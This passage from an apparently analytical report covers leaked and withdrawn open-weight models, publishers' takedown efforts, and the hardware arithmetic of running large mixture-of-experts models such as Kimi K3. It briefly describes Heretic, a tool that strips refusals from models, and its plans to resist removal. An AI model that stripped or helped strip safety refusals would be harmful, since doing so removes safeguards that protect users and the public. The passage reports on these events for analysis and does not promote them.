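### Models that escaped or that the publisher withdrew

The leak of a Mistral model in January 2024 began much like the LLaMA leak, with an anonymous user uploading a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral-medium, a closed model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a quantised and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2. It was therefore a dense model, not a mixture of experts.

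Mensch suggested in a comment on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal. This was probably sensible, because the model was already out of date by Mistral's standards and a legal fight would have drawn more attention to it. Mistral gave early access to far fewer people than Meta did with LLaMA, but one employee of one customer still leaked the model.

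Researchers at Microsoft made WizardLM-2 8x22B by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral's mixture-of-experts model. They published it deliberately on 15 April 2024, but deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority quotes the team as saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for offensive or harmful output, because it was unfamiliar with a new release process. The team apologised and promised to complete the test quickly.

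404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model in the meantime and uploaded it again. The model was the same size as Mixtral 8x22B, so anyone with a fast connection could download it in well under an hour.

One of the copies, *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (alpindale, 2024), was still on Hugging Face in July 2026. It reproduces Microsoft's announcement of the release.

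Companies kept the model too. The inference provider OctoAI had put it online almost immediately as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI ran its own tests rather than simply taking it down, and published them in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Two years later, customers could still buy access elsewhere. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) lists a price of $0.62 per million tokens, and DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) lists $0.48. Both pages still present it as a Microsoft model.

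Microsoft does not seem to have pursued any of these copies, and it would have had few legal grounds to do so. It had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which a publisher cannot revoke by deleting the original. Meta could argue that nobody had permission to share LLaMA, but a publisher that withdraws an openly licensed model has usually given that permission already.

The withdrawal had some effect. People could no longer find the model on Microsoft's pages, and everyone else could learn from the announcement that it had missed a safety check. OctoAI's tests suggest that some companies took this seriously. But dozens of strangers, rather than Microsoft, could now decide whether to keep offering the model, and each could weigh the risk as they liked.

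Meta was more successful in getting models removed in May 2026. Heretic is a free program that strips refusals from language models, and its developers had published altered versions of Llama. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports that a company representing Meta emailed the developers a legal notice, and that they removed all Llama derivatives from the repositories they controlled. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the same account, though both articles seem to rely on the project's own statement.

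That removal covered only the project's own uploads. 10a Labs found that most compressed copies of such models come from accounts that did not make the original modification, and a notice to Heretic does not affect those copies. The project also responded by setting up a mirror of its code in Germany and announcing that it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single host, which would make later removals harder.

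### What takedowns achieve

Takedowns make weights harder to find. While llama-dl was offline, a newcomer who did not know of another fast mirror had to find the torrent and wait perhaps six hours instead of 98 minutes. In the Hugging Face discussion *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, edmundronald asked for a torrent of a model file. Another user replied that one existed but they could not legally link to it, and told him to look on a chat server. A third participant guessed that a torrent was meant to protect the files from Meta's notices. The threat of a takedown made this user's search longer, but it also gave people a reason to spread the weights by a method that is harder to stop.

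The best evidence that one notice can undo a lot of copying comes from outside AI. After the torrent site RARBG closed in May 2023, archivists collected its magnet links on GitHub, and others copied their repositories to preserve the links. TorrentFreak reports that a single takedown request undid most of this effort, though the links may well have survived elsewhere.

Takedowns and the threat of a lawsuit probably also keep established companies away from leaked weights. Presser warned readers of llama-dl to expect to hear from Facebook's lawyers if they charged for access to LLaMA. The developers of llama.cpp, which made it practical to run LLaMA on a laptop, were also careful. In a post about a major improvement to the program, contributor Justine (2023) told new users to request access from Meta, although the torrent had been public for a month.

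Several companies openly sold access to WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, which its licence, unlike LLaMA's, allowed. This suggests that companies care much more about legal risk than about the publisher's wishes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of takedown notices, because LLaMA's non-commercial licence would have deterred many companies even if Meta had never sent a notice.

There is less evidence about casual copying. Delangue's warning and the risk of losing an account presumably stopped some people from uploading LLaMA, and GitHub's figures show that most users don't contest a removal. But there is no reliable count of how many people downloaded the leaked weights, and no reliable estimate of how many more would have done so without the notices.

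Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the outcome was worse than either a closed or an open release. He told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it. This is a strong objection to relying on takedowns against well-prepared attackers, who will spend an evening searching for a torrent. It is less convincing for spam and petty fraud, where people tend to use whatever is easiest to get and may switch to another tool if this one takes a few hours to find.

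Takedowns may have more effect on today's largest models than they had on LLaMA. Most people cannot run a model such as Kimi K3 at home, so they use it through an inference provider, a business that is easy to locate and has revenue to lose in a lawsuit. If a developer had a valid legal claim, notices to a few providers could cut off most ordinary users, though anyone with enough hardware could still download and run the files.

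## Memory and computation in a mixture of experts

Whether someone who has downloaded a model can run it depends mainly on how many weights it has, how many it uses for each token, and how many bits each weight takes up. Simple arithmetic with these numbers gives the memory a model needs and an upper limit on its speed. It also shows why a company with many users can run a large mixture of experts much more cheaply per token than one person can.

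### The layer formula

The output of a mixture-of-experts layer for one token is a weighted sum over the k experts that the router has chosen:

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

- x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the experts. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, this list has 7,168 numbers.
- E_i(x) is the output of expert i, another list of numbers.
- g_i(x) is a single number from the router that sets how much expert i counts for this token.
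- y is the combined output.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router gives the experts scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The router picks experts 1 and 3 and divides their scores by their sum, 0.9, so that the new scores add up to 1. The output is then 0.67 E_1(x) + 0.33 E_3(x). This saves computation because the software never calculates E_2(x) or E_4(x).

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how K3's router chooses 16 experts out of 896. The router multiplies x by a table of its own weights to get one number per expert, and converts each number into a score between 0 and 1. It adds a correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest results. It then rescales those experts' original scores, without the corrections, to get the values of g_i(x). The corrections therefore affect which experts the router picks, but not how much each one counts.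 They are meant to prevent some experts from getting most of the tokens while others sit idle.

### Why every expert has to stay within reach

K3 has 92 layers with experts, so it contains 82,432 experts in total. It uses only 1,472 of them for any one token, but the next token may need different ones.

The software can't work out all of a token's experts in advance. The router in layer 50 takes the output of layer 49 as its input, so it can't choose experts until layer 49 has finished. By then, the experts must already be in memory that the processor can read quickly. Software can instead keep some experts in slower memory and fetch them on demand, but this usually makes the model much slower.

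Moonshot AI trained K3 with a method called Quantile Balancing, which sets the router's corrections so that every expert gets about the same number of tokens. This makes good use of the hardware, but it also means that no small group of experts processes most of the tokens, so a user can't simply leave out most of the experts.

### Three rules of thumb

A byte is 8 bits, so the memory for the weights is:

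memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight / 8

This leaves out the memory for the text the model is working on, which can be large.

For each active weight, the processor does one multiplication and one addition. It multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. The computation is therefore roughly:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

This slightly underestimates the work for long texts, because attention also has to compare each new token with earlier ones.

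Speed for a single user usually depends less on computation than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory. The processor has room for only a small part of the model at a time, so it must read the active weights again for every token. It can't read them once and produce several tokens, because each token depends on the one before. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

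Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, has about 1 trillion total parameters and about 32 billion active ones, according to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. The original Kimi K2's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the same rounded sizes, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists that model more exactly at 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active.

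At 4 bits per weight, K2.6's 1 trillion weights take up 1 trillion × 4 / 8 bytes, or 500 GB. For each token it reads 32 billion of those weights, or 16 GB. A machine that reads 800 GB per second can therefore produce at most 800 / 16 = 50 tokens per second. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 500 GB for each token, so the same machine could produce at most 1.6 tokens per second, which is too slow for most purposes.

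At 50 tokens per second, K2.6 needs about 3.2 trillion operations per second. A modern data-centre GPU can do hundreds of trillions, so it would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

The comparison somewhat overstates the design's advantage, because a dense model would probably need far fewer than 1 trillion weights to be as good as K2.6. A dense model with 32 billion weights would run just as fast and fit in 16 GB, but it would almost certainly be worse. A mixture of experts uses extra memory to get a better model for the same amount of computation.

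### Five published models compared

The table applies the rules to five mixtures of experts. The sizes of Mixtral, Grok-1 and DeepSeek-R1 come from their developers' release documents. xAI said that 25% of Grok-1's weights, or about 79 billion, are active.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 16 | 93 GB | 26 GB |
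| Grok-1 | 314 billion | about 79 billion | 8 | 314 GB | 79 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 | 671 GB | 37 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4 | 500 GB | 16 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4.25 | 1.49 TB | 55 GB |

The results for Grok-1 and DeepSeek-R1 are within 3% of the sizes of their torrents. The 87 GB figure for Mixtral's torrent seems too low, probably because it is in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones.

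K2.6 has 21 times as many weights as Mixtral but reads less data per token. One reason is that it stores its weights at 4 bits instead of 16. The other is that developers now activate a much smaller share of each model, down from 28% in Mixtral to about 3% in K2.6. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also activates about 3%, or 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

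### Inside Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's model description lists 93 layers, one of them dense. Each of the other 92 has 896 experts that the router can choose from and two shared experts that process every token.

The chosen experts work on a compressed version of the token. The layer shrinks x from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, sends this shorter list z to the 16 experts, and adds up their outputs. It then rescales the sum, expands it back to 7,168 numbers and adds the output of the shared experts, S(x), which work on the uncompressed list. In symbols, following Li and colleagues:

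y = Expand(Rescale(Σ g_i(x) E_i(z))) + S(x)

The compression reduces traffic between GPUs. K3's experts don't fit on one GPU, so the machine has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and collect the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026) that this traffic grows with the number of active experts and with how many numbers each one receives. Kimi K2 sent 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts. K3 sends half as many to each of 16, so it uses twice as many experts with no extra traffic.

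Moonshot AI also changed how K3's layers pass on information. Normally a layer receives only the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs. K3's Attention Residuals let a layer draw directly on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, using learned weights for each block.

Each expert consists of three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 weights, about 33 million weights in all. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion weights. GenAI Assembling reports a total of 2.78 trillion, so these experts make up about 98% of the model. The remaining 57 billion or so weights are in attention, the shared experts and a few smaller parts.

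This breakdown explains why an early estimate of K3's active parameters, 50 billion, was less than half of the official 104 billion. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives exactly 50 billion, but that calculation counts only a fraction of attention and the shared experts, when every token goes through all of them. The chosen experts account for about 49 billion active parameters, and the parts that always run account for the other 55 billion.

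The size of the download is also larger than the simple rule suggests. K3 uses a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds one 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 32 weights. That makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 TB for 2.8 trillion weights. But the files on Hugging Face take up 1.56 TB. The settings listed on SemiAnalysis's page about K3 show that Moonshot AI did not compress attention, the shared experts, the dense layer or the layer that produces the final output. If all the weights outside the chosen-from experts take 16 bits, the sum comes out right:

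- 2.72 trillion expert weights at 4.25 bits take up 1.45 TB.
- 57 billion other weights at 16 bits take up 0.11 TB.

The uncompressed parts add little to the download but a lot to the data K3 reads for each token. The parts that always run come to 111 GB, while the chosen experts, 16 per layer, come to about 26 GB across all layers. K3 therefore reads about 137 GB per token, not the 55 GB in the table, so the rule of thumb overstates its maximum speed by a factor of 2.5. K2.6 probably also keeps its always-active parts at higher precision, in which case its actual maximum speed is below 50 tokens per second.

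K3.1 Pro has the same published sizes as K3, so these numbers very probably apply to it as well.

### The hardware K3 needs

K3 needs one very expensive server to run at the precision Moonshot AI released. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, lists a minimum of eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs and warns that the model barely fits. Eight B300s have roughly 2.3 TB of memory in total. Eight of NVIDIA's older B200s have about 1.5 TB, slightly less than the weights alone take up, so vLLM requires sixteen.

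Other recommendations are much higher:

| Source | Hardware for K3 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8 B300, 8 MI355X or 16 B200 | Minimum |
| NVIDIA | 16 GB300, 32 H200 or 48 GB200 | Ready-made layouts for serving users |
| Moonshot AI | 64 or more accelerators | Efficient service |

NVIDIA's numbers come from the documentation for Dynamo, its software for coordinating groups of GPUs. In its launch post of 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) because K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections, but 64 is not a minimum. That efficiency matters much more to a company that sells access to K3 than to someone who only wants to run it.

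One server is enough to run K3 at a good speed. The vLLM project measured 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight GB300s, which have the same type of GPU as the B300. Each GPU can read about 8 TB per second, and each token requires reading 137 GB, so eight GPUs could generate at most about 467 tokens per second. K3 reached about a quarter of that.

Doubling the number of GPUs to 16 doubled the available bandwidth but raised the speed only to 118 tokens per second. Something other than bandwidth must have limited the speed, most likely the time the GPUs spend exchanging results in each of the 93 layers. The bandwidth rule gives an upper limit on speed, and a model spread over many chips can run much slower.

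Speculative decoding lets K3 produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small helper model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks all the predictions in one step and keeps those it accepts. With a helper that predicts seven tokens at a time, vLLM's speed on eight GPUs rose from 111 to 331 tokens per second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on coding and similar tasks, but only 2.6 on creative writing.

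A university, a mid-sized company or a government department can therefore run K3 without asking a provider, at a speed comfortable for one person. Very few individuals own such a server, but they can rent one.

### Why many users make K3 cheaper to run

A provider combines its users' requests into a batch, so that each time the GPUs read the weights they produce one token for every user. In a dense model, the GPUs read all the weights once per step, whether the batch contains one token or 64, so with 64 users they read 1/64 as much weight data per token as with one.

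In a mixture of experts, different tokens need different experts, so a larger batch also means more weights to read. Suppose that K3's router picks experts uniformly and independently for each token. The chance that a token does not use a particular expert is 1 − 16/896, or about 98.2%. With B tokens in the batch, the share of a layer's experts that at least one token uses is:

1 − (1 − 16/896)^B

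This table applies the formula to the sizes above. The speeds are upper limits for eight GPUs that together read 64 TB per second, and they leave out the memory traffic for users' texts.

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts used | Weights read per step | Weights read per token | Maximum speed per user | Maximum speed for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 137 GB | 137 GB | 467 tokens/s | 467 tokens/s |
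| 8 | 13% | 305 GB | 38 GB | 210 tokens/s | 1,700 tokens/s |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 GB | 17 GB | 58 tokens/s | 3,700 tokens/s |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 GB | 6 GB | 41 tokens/s | 10,600 tokens/s |

In small batches, adding users barely reduces the amount of expert weights read per token. With a batch of eight, most tokens use experts that no other token uses, and nearly all the saving comes from attention and the shared experts. Once the batch uses almost every expert, additional tokens add hardly any reading. Going from 64 to 256 tokens quadruples the output but increases the data read per step by only 40%.

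When K3 processes 256 tokens at once, it reads about as much from memory per token as a dense model of the same size would, so it no longer saves bandwidth. It still does about 27 times less computation. The design therefore helps a single user mainly by lowering bandwidth and a busy provider mainly by lowering computation.

Measurements by Li and colleagues are consistent with this. They ran the expert part of one K3 layer on 32 GB200s, with artificial inputs. A batch of 64 tokens took 128 microseconds. A batch of 4,096 tokens, 64 times as many, took 240 microseconds, less than twice as long. A complete model serving real users would not scale as well, but even a much smaller effect would matter.

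In practice, routing is uneven, and tokens from similar texts tend to use some of the same experts, so a batch of similar requests probably needs fewer experts than the formula gives. But if many tokens need experts on the same GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it. Providers can reduce this waiting by moving or copying heavily used experts, and vLLM includes an optional tool for doing so.

Spreading the experts over more GPUs also helps. When a provider splits K3's experts over 8 GPUs, each GPU holds 112 experts per layer, or about 181 GB of expert weights. With 64 GPUs, each holds 14 per layer, or about 23 GB. That leaves more memory for users' texts, and each GPU receives tokens for its experts from a much larger pool of users. This is probably the main reason for Moonshot AI's recommendation.

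Providers still have to choose between speed for each user and total output. According to vLLM, splitting every layer across a few GPUs gives users fast answers but limits how many people the system can serve. Spreading the experts over many GPUs serves more people, but the network between them can slow each user's answers.

The advantage for providers shows in their prices. On 30 July 2026, SemiAnalysis found that every provider of K3 on OpenRouter charged at least $15 per million output tokens. A private eight-GPU server generating 331 tokens per second all day and night would produce about 29 million tokens, which would cost roughly $430 from a provider. Renting the GPUs for the day would very probably cost more, and hardly anyone generates text around the clock. The comparison leaves out the charge for input, which can be the larger part of the bill when prompts are very long.

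Most people who use K3 would therefore save money by going through a provider, even though the weights are free. Someone who wants to avoid a provider's rules or records may be willing to pay more to run the model themselves.

A single user still benefits from batching when K3 reads a prompt, because all the tokens are already available and K3 can process thousands of them together. A 1,000-token prompt uses nearly every expert in every layer, but the GPUs need to read each expert only once.

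### The memory cost of long contexts

The context is all the text a model has to take into account, including the user's documents and the model's own earlier answers. Attention needs information about every earlier token in it. To avoid recalculating this for each new token, the software stores the results in what engineers call the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, and each user normally needs a separate one. Its size for one user is:

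tokens × attention layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number

A version of K3 with ordinary attention in all 93 layers would have 96 attention heads per layer, each storing 256 numbers per token. At one byte per number, that is about 2.3 MB per token. A context of K3's maximum length, 1,048,576 tokens, would take up 2.4 TB, more than the model itself.

Moonshot AI avoided this in two ways. Only 24 of the layers keep a record of every token, and each compresses it to about 576 numbers per token instead of 24,576. That reduces the cache to about 14 KB per token, or 14.5 GB for a full-length context. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. These summaries take up about 430 MB per user, regardless of the text's length.

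When a user continues a conversation, the software can save a lot of time by reusing its earlier work, but the fixed-size summary can't be rolled back to an earlier point in the text. vLLM therefore saves copies of the summary at the end of each prompt and at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. At that interval, a full-length context needs about 32 copies, which take up another 14 GB. SemiAnalysis concludes that in practice even this type of attention does not use a constant amount of memory.

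Context memory can limit the size of a batch long before bandwidth does. SemiAnalysis tested K3 on a single B300 server by replaying recorded Claude Code sessions, in which the typical request contained 142,000 tokens of input. With the weights loaded, the GPUs had room for 3.25 million tokens of context. Output rose with the number of simultaneous sessions, up to about eight. Beyond that, the software kept discarding contexts it would soon need again, so it reused less than 10% of its earlier work when it could have reused about 95%.

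The server's total of 3.25 million tokens is probably this small because the simplest way of splitting K3 across GPUs gives each GPU a full copy of the cache. At 14 KB per token, one copy takes up about 45 GB. Eight copies take up 360 GB, a large part of the space left after the weights.

Providers can move inactive contexts to the server's ordinary memory, and from there to disk. In vLLM's instructions for K3, one configuration for AMD's GPUs reserves 2.4 TB of ordinary memory for this. The instructions also recommend several servers for production traffic. One server may be enough for a small group that asks short questions, but a company whose programmers all run long coding sessions will need more.

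## Running large models on cheaper hardware

People without an eight-GPU server can run a model with a trillion or more weights if they accept lower quality, lower speed or both. They can shrink the weights, keep most of them outside the GPU, or spread them over several machines, and many users combine these methods.

### Quantising to 2 or 3 bits

To quantise a model, software splits the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest allowed level. Three bits per weight allow eight levels, and two bits allow four. Suppose the four levels are −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The weights 0.8, 0.2, −0.5 and −0.1 then become 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, so the last two weights, which were different, are now the same.

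Some parts of a model tolerate rounding much better than others, so newer methods run sample text through the model, measure where rounding does the most damage, and use more bits there. baa-ai's *Kimi K2.6 RAM GGUF* offers two versions of K2.6 that keep attention at 5 to 8 bits and store the experts at 2 or 3 bits. They take up 344 GB and 447 GB, compared with 595 GB for Unsloth's lossless version, and both fit on a machine with 512 GB of memory.

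Deciding how many bits to use for each part of a model takes little compute. *Q-Strata* (2026) needed 23 to 89 GPU-hours per model, though its models were much smaller than K2.6. One uploader does this work once, and everyone else downloads the result.

Going down to 3 bits reduces quality only a little, but going down to 2 bits reduces it a lot. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) cut Mixtral 8x7B from 96.8 GB to 19.3 GB at 3 bits and 13.1 GB at 2 bits. *GEMQ* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights. The table gives average scores over several tests and, separately, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

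| Model | Bits per expert weight | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16 | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 70.9 | 64.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 62.6 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2.5 | 60.7 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 53.8 | 28.6 |

Multiple-choice tests probably understate the damage from compression, because the model doesn't have to write anything. *ProQuant* (2026) tested two Qwen models with 30 to 35 billion weights on written tasks. At about 2.5 bits per weight, earlier methods lowered scores on school-level arithmetic problems only from 96% to about 94 or 95%, but scores on the much harder MATH-500 fell from 95% to between 40 and 52%. On a test of calling outside tools, which agents do constantly, scores fell from 63% to 30%. *ProQuant*'s own method does better, averaging 67 and 61 on the two models at only 1.5 bits,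 compared with about 81 without compression.

Larger models may lose less quality when compressed, but there is little evidence for this. Unsloth's guide to Kimi K3 lists an 861 GB version, at about 2.5 bits per weight, whose most likely next token matches the original's 90% of the time. The smallest version, at 594 GB and an average of about 1.7 bits per weight, matches 79% of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, since a sentence can often continue in several good ways. But a long task has thousands of chances for a harmful one, and Unsloth doesn't publish scores on standard tests for these versions.

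Unsloth publishes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The original K3 scores 1.46, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 1/1.46, or 69%, on (geometric) average. The 594 GB version scores 2.58, or 39%. According to Unsloth, someone else's 619 GB version scores 54.6, or about 2%, which would make it useless despite its larger size. Unsloth is comparing its own work with a rival's, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

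The smallest version of K3 needs almost exactly as much memory as the lossless version of K2.6, about 610 GB. A user with that much memory can run either a badly degraded K3 or the older model intact, but these figures don't show which is better.

### Keeping the experts in ordinary memory

Ordinary computer memory is slower than GPU memory but much cheaper, and a mixture of experts reads only a small part of its expert weights for each token. Programs such as KTransformers and llama.cpp take advantage of this:

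1. The software loads attention and the shared experts, which every token needs, onto the GPU. All the other experts go into ordinary memory.
2. In each layer, the GPU runs attention and the router picks the experts.
3. The computer's main processor, the CPU, reads those experts and does their calculations where they are.
4. The CPU sends back only the result, a short list of numbers, and the GPU goes on to the next layer.

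*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements. The test machine had two server CPUs, 1.15 TB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090s, which are gaming GPUs with 32 GB each. It ran the original 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens per second and Kimi K2 at 22.4. On a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1, which needs 404 GB, the paper's system reached 28 tokens per second, compared with 22 for KTransformers and 14 for a variant of llama.cpp.

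This method doesn't by itself reduce quality. On two knowledge tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored within about 1.2 points of their developers' own results, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to settings.

Long prompts used to be the weak point, because processing a prompt takes a lot of computation and CPUs are slow at it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would need about 100 seconds to process a 32,000-token prompt. Their system streams experts to the GPU while the GPU computes with earlier ones, and processes the same prompt in 30 seconds.

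This setup still can't serve many people at once. Two simultaneous requests got about 17 tokens per second each, and six produced only 1.6 times the total output of one. As with small batches on a GPU server, the requests share few experts.

Kimi K3 suits this method less well than K2 does. Its 111 GB of always-active parts would not fit on two gaming GPUs, so a user would have to compress those too or leave some of them in slower memory.

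### Caching experts on the GPU

If the GPU has spare memory, software can also keep some experts there, and the GPU runs them as soon as the router picks them. For any other expert, the software must either run it on the CPU or copy it to the GPU. *MoBiLE* (2025) identifies the limited speed of the connection to the GPU as a substantial bottleneck when copying experts.

The benefit of caching depends on the hit rate, the share of selected experts that are already in the cache. If a model uses all its experts equally, a cache that holds 10% of them has a hit rate of about 10%, which barely helps. Expert use on real text is more repetitive than that, but *HybriMoE* (2025) describes it as highly unstable. Its system scores experts to decide which to keep, fetches likely ones early, and splits the rest of the work between CPU and GPU. It generated text 1.7 times as fast as the best earlier system.

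*Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) decides while the model runs whether to copy each expert to the GPU or run it on the CPU. It compares the time each option would take, given how many tokens are waiting for that expert. Copying is faster when many tokens share the expert, as they do in a long prompt.

Speculative decoding also helps, because each fetched expert can then process several predicted tokens at once. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Inference by Hiding Offloading Latency with Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports up to 2.5 times the output of earlier offloading systems. *MoBiLE* instead uses fewer experts for most tokens and the full number only for important ones, which increases speed but reduces accuracy somewhat.

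### Reading experts from disk

A user whose ordinary memory is also too small can leave the experts on a solid-state drive and read them when the router picks them. The drive then sets the speed:

tokens per second ≤ drive speed / ((1 − h) × bytes of active weights)

Here h is the share of those weights already in memory. At 2 bits, K2.6's 32 billion active weights take up 8 GB. With nothing cached, a drive that reads 7 GB per second therefore gives 7/8, or about 0.9, tokens per second. Users who run models of this class from disk report about 1 token per second, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* predicts slightly less.

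The easiest improvement is to keep the always-active weights in memory, so that only the experts the router picks are read from the drive. In DeepSeek-R1, these experts hold 20.4 billion of the 37 billion active weights. At 2 bits per weight, they take up 5.1 GB, which raises the limit to 1.4 tokens per second. If half of the experts a token needs are also in memory, the limit doubles to 2.7. The limit also rises in proportion to drive speed, and Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* measured reads of 11 GB per second.

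K3 at its released precision is much slower. The experts chosen for each token total 26 GB, so reading them from the same 7 GB/s drive takes 3.7 seconds per token, or about an hour for 1,000 tokens, even if the 111 GB of always-active weights is in memory.

Layer-by-layer routing also prevents software from hiding this delay by reading ahead. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, made reading ahead possible by changing the model. They trained small add-ons that choose each layer's experts one token early, and the model uses those experts even when the original router would have picked others. Further training restored most of the lost quality. A model with 35 billion weights ran at about 20 tokens per second in 3 GiB of memory and scored within a few points of the uncompressed version on average. Nobody seems to have shown the same for a model with a trillion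 weights.

Reading from disk also increases electricity use. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) argues this from simulations of data-centre systems, so its numbers don't apply directly to a home computer, whose user may not care about the extra electricity.

Small devices can gain less from a mixture of experts than its active parameter count suggests. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that on edge devices with slow memory, the resources needed to run a model scaled with its total parameters. That conflicts with the simple bandwidth rule and with the laptop trial of Gemma 4, where the version with more total but fewer active weights was faster. The results probably differ because the models filled different shares of their devices' memory.

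### Removing experts

Pruning deletes some experts for good, which makes the file smaller. The best-documented method is REAP, from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*. It runs sample text through the model and gives each expert j a score:

S_j = average of g_j(x) × ‖E_j(x)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

As in the layer formula, g_j(x) is the router's weight for expert j and E_j(x) is that expert's output, and the bars denote the size of the output. The software deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, along with their entries in the router. The router then selects the usual number of experts from those that remain.

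REAP keeps an expert that handles few tokens if it changes them a lot, and may remove a heavily used one that contributes little. This matters for K3 because its training spread tokens evenly over the experts, so token counts would be little help in identifying which ones are expendable.

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi K2 and from Qwen3-Coder-480B, and accuracy on code generation fell by at most 2%. The same cut would shrink the lossless version of Kimi K2.6 from 595 GB to a little over 300 GB. It would not reduce the amount of data read per token, because each token would still go through the same number of experts.

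Merging similar experts is an alternative to pruning, but it often works worse. Suppose the router mixes two experts 80:20 for one token and 20:80 for another. A merged expert has one fixed mixture, say 50:50, which is wrong for both. After pruning, the router can still weight each surviving expert separately. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares the two approaches on multilingual production tasks and also favours pruning.

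The sample text largely determines which abilities survive pruning. A model pruned with programming examples may keep nearly all its programming skill but lose a language or a field of knowledge that the examples didn't cover. That is a serious drawback for a general assistant, but a user with one narrow purpose may not notice.

### Splitting a model over several machines

Several computers together can hold a model that is too large for any one of them. In the simplest arrangement, each machine stores a consecutive group of layers and passes its output to the next. For K2, that output is 7,168 numbers per token, about 14 KB at 16 bits, so an ordinary network is fast enough. But the machines process each token one after another, so a single user gets no extra speed.

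The alternative is to give every machine a share of every layer. The machines can then read their weights at the same time, but they need a very fast connection to exchange results in each layer. Apple markets its Mac Studio desktop for this use. According to Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026), Apple claims that four linked machines run AI models up to three times as fast as one.

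Each of those Macs can have 512 GB of memory shared between its CPU and GPU. Four of them hold K3 at its released precision, and two hold the 861 GB version. Unsloth suggests running the 594 GB version on one 512 GB Mac linked to a second device with 128 GB.

### The memory shortage of 2026

All these methods replace expensive GPU memory with something cheaper, but in 2026 the cheaper kinds also became expensive. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that server memory prices would rise by more than 60% in the first quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives TrendForce's smaller forecasts for the fourth quarter, 10 to 15% for ordinary memory and 15 to 20% for the flash chips in solid-state drives, so reading from disk costs more too.

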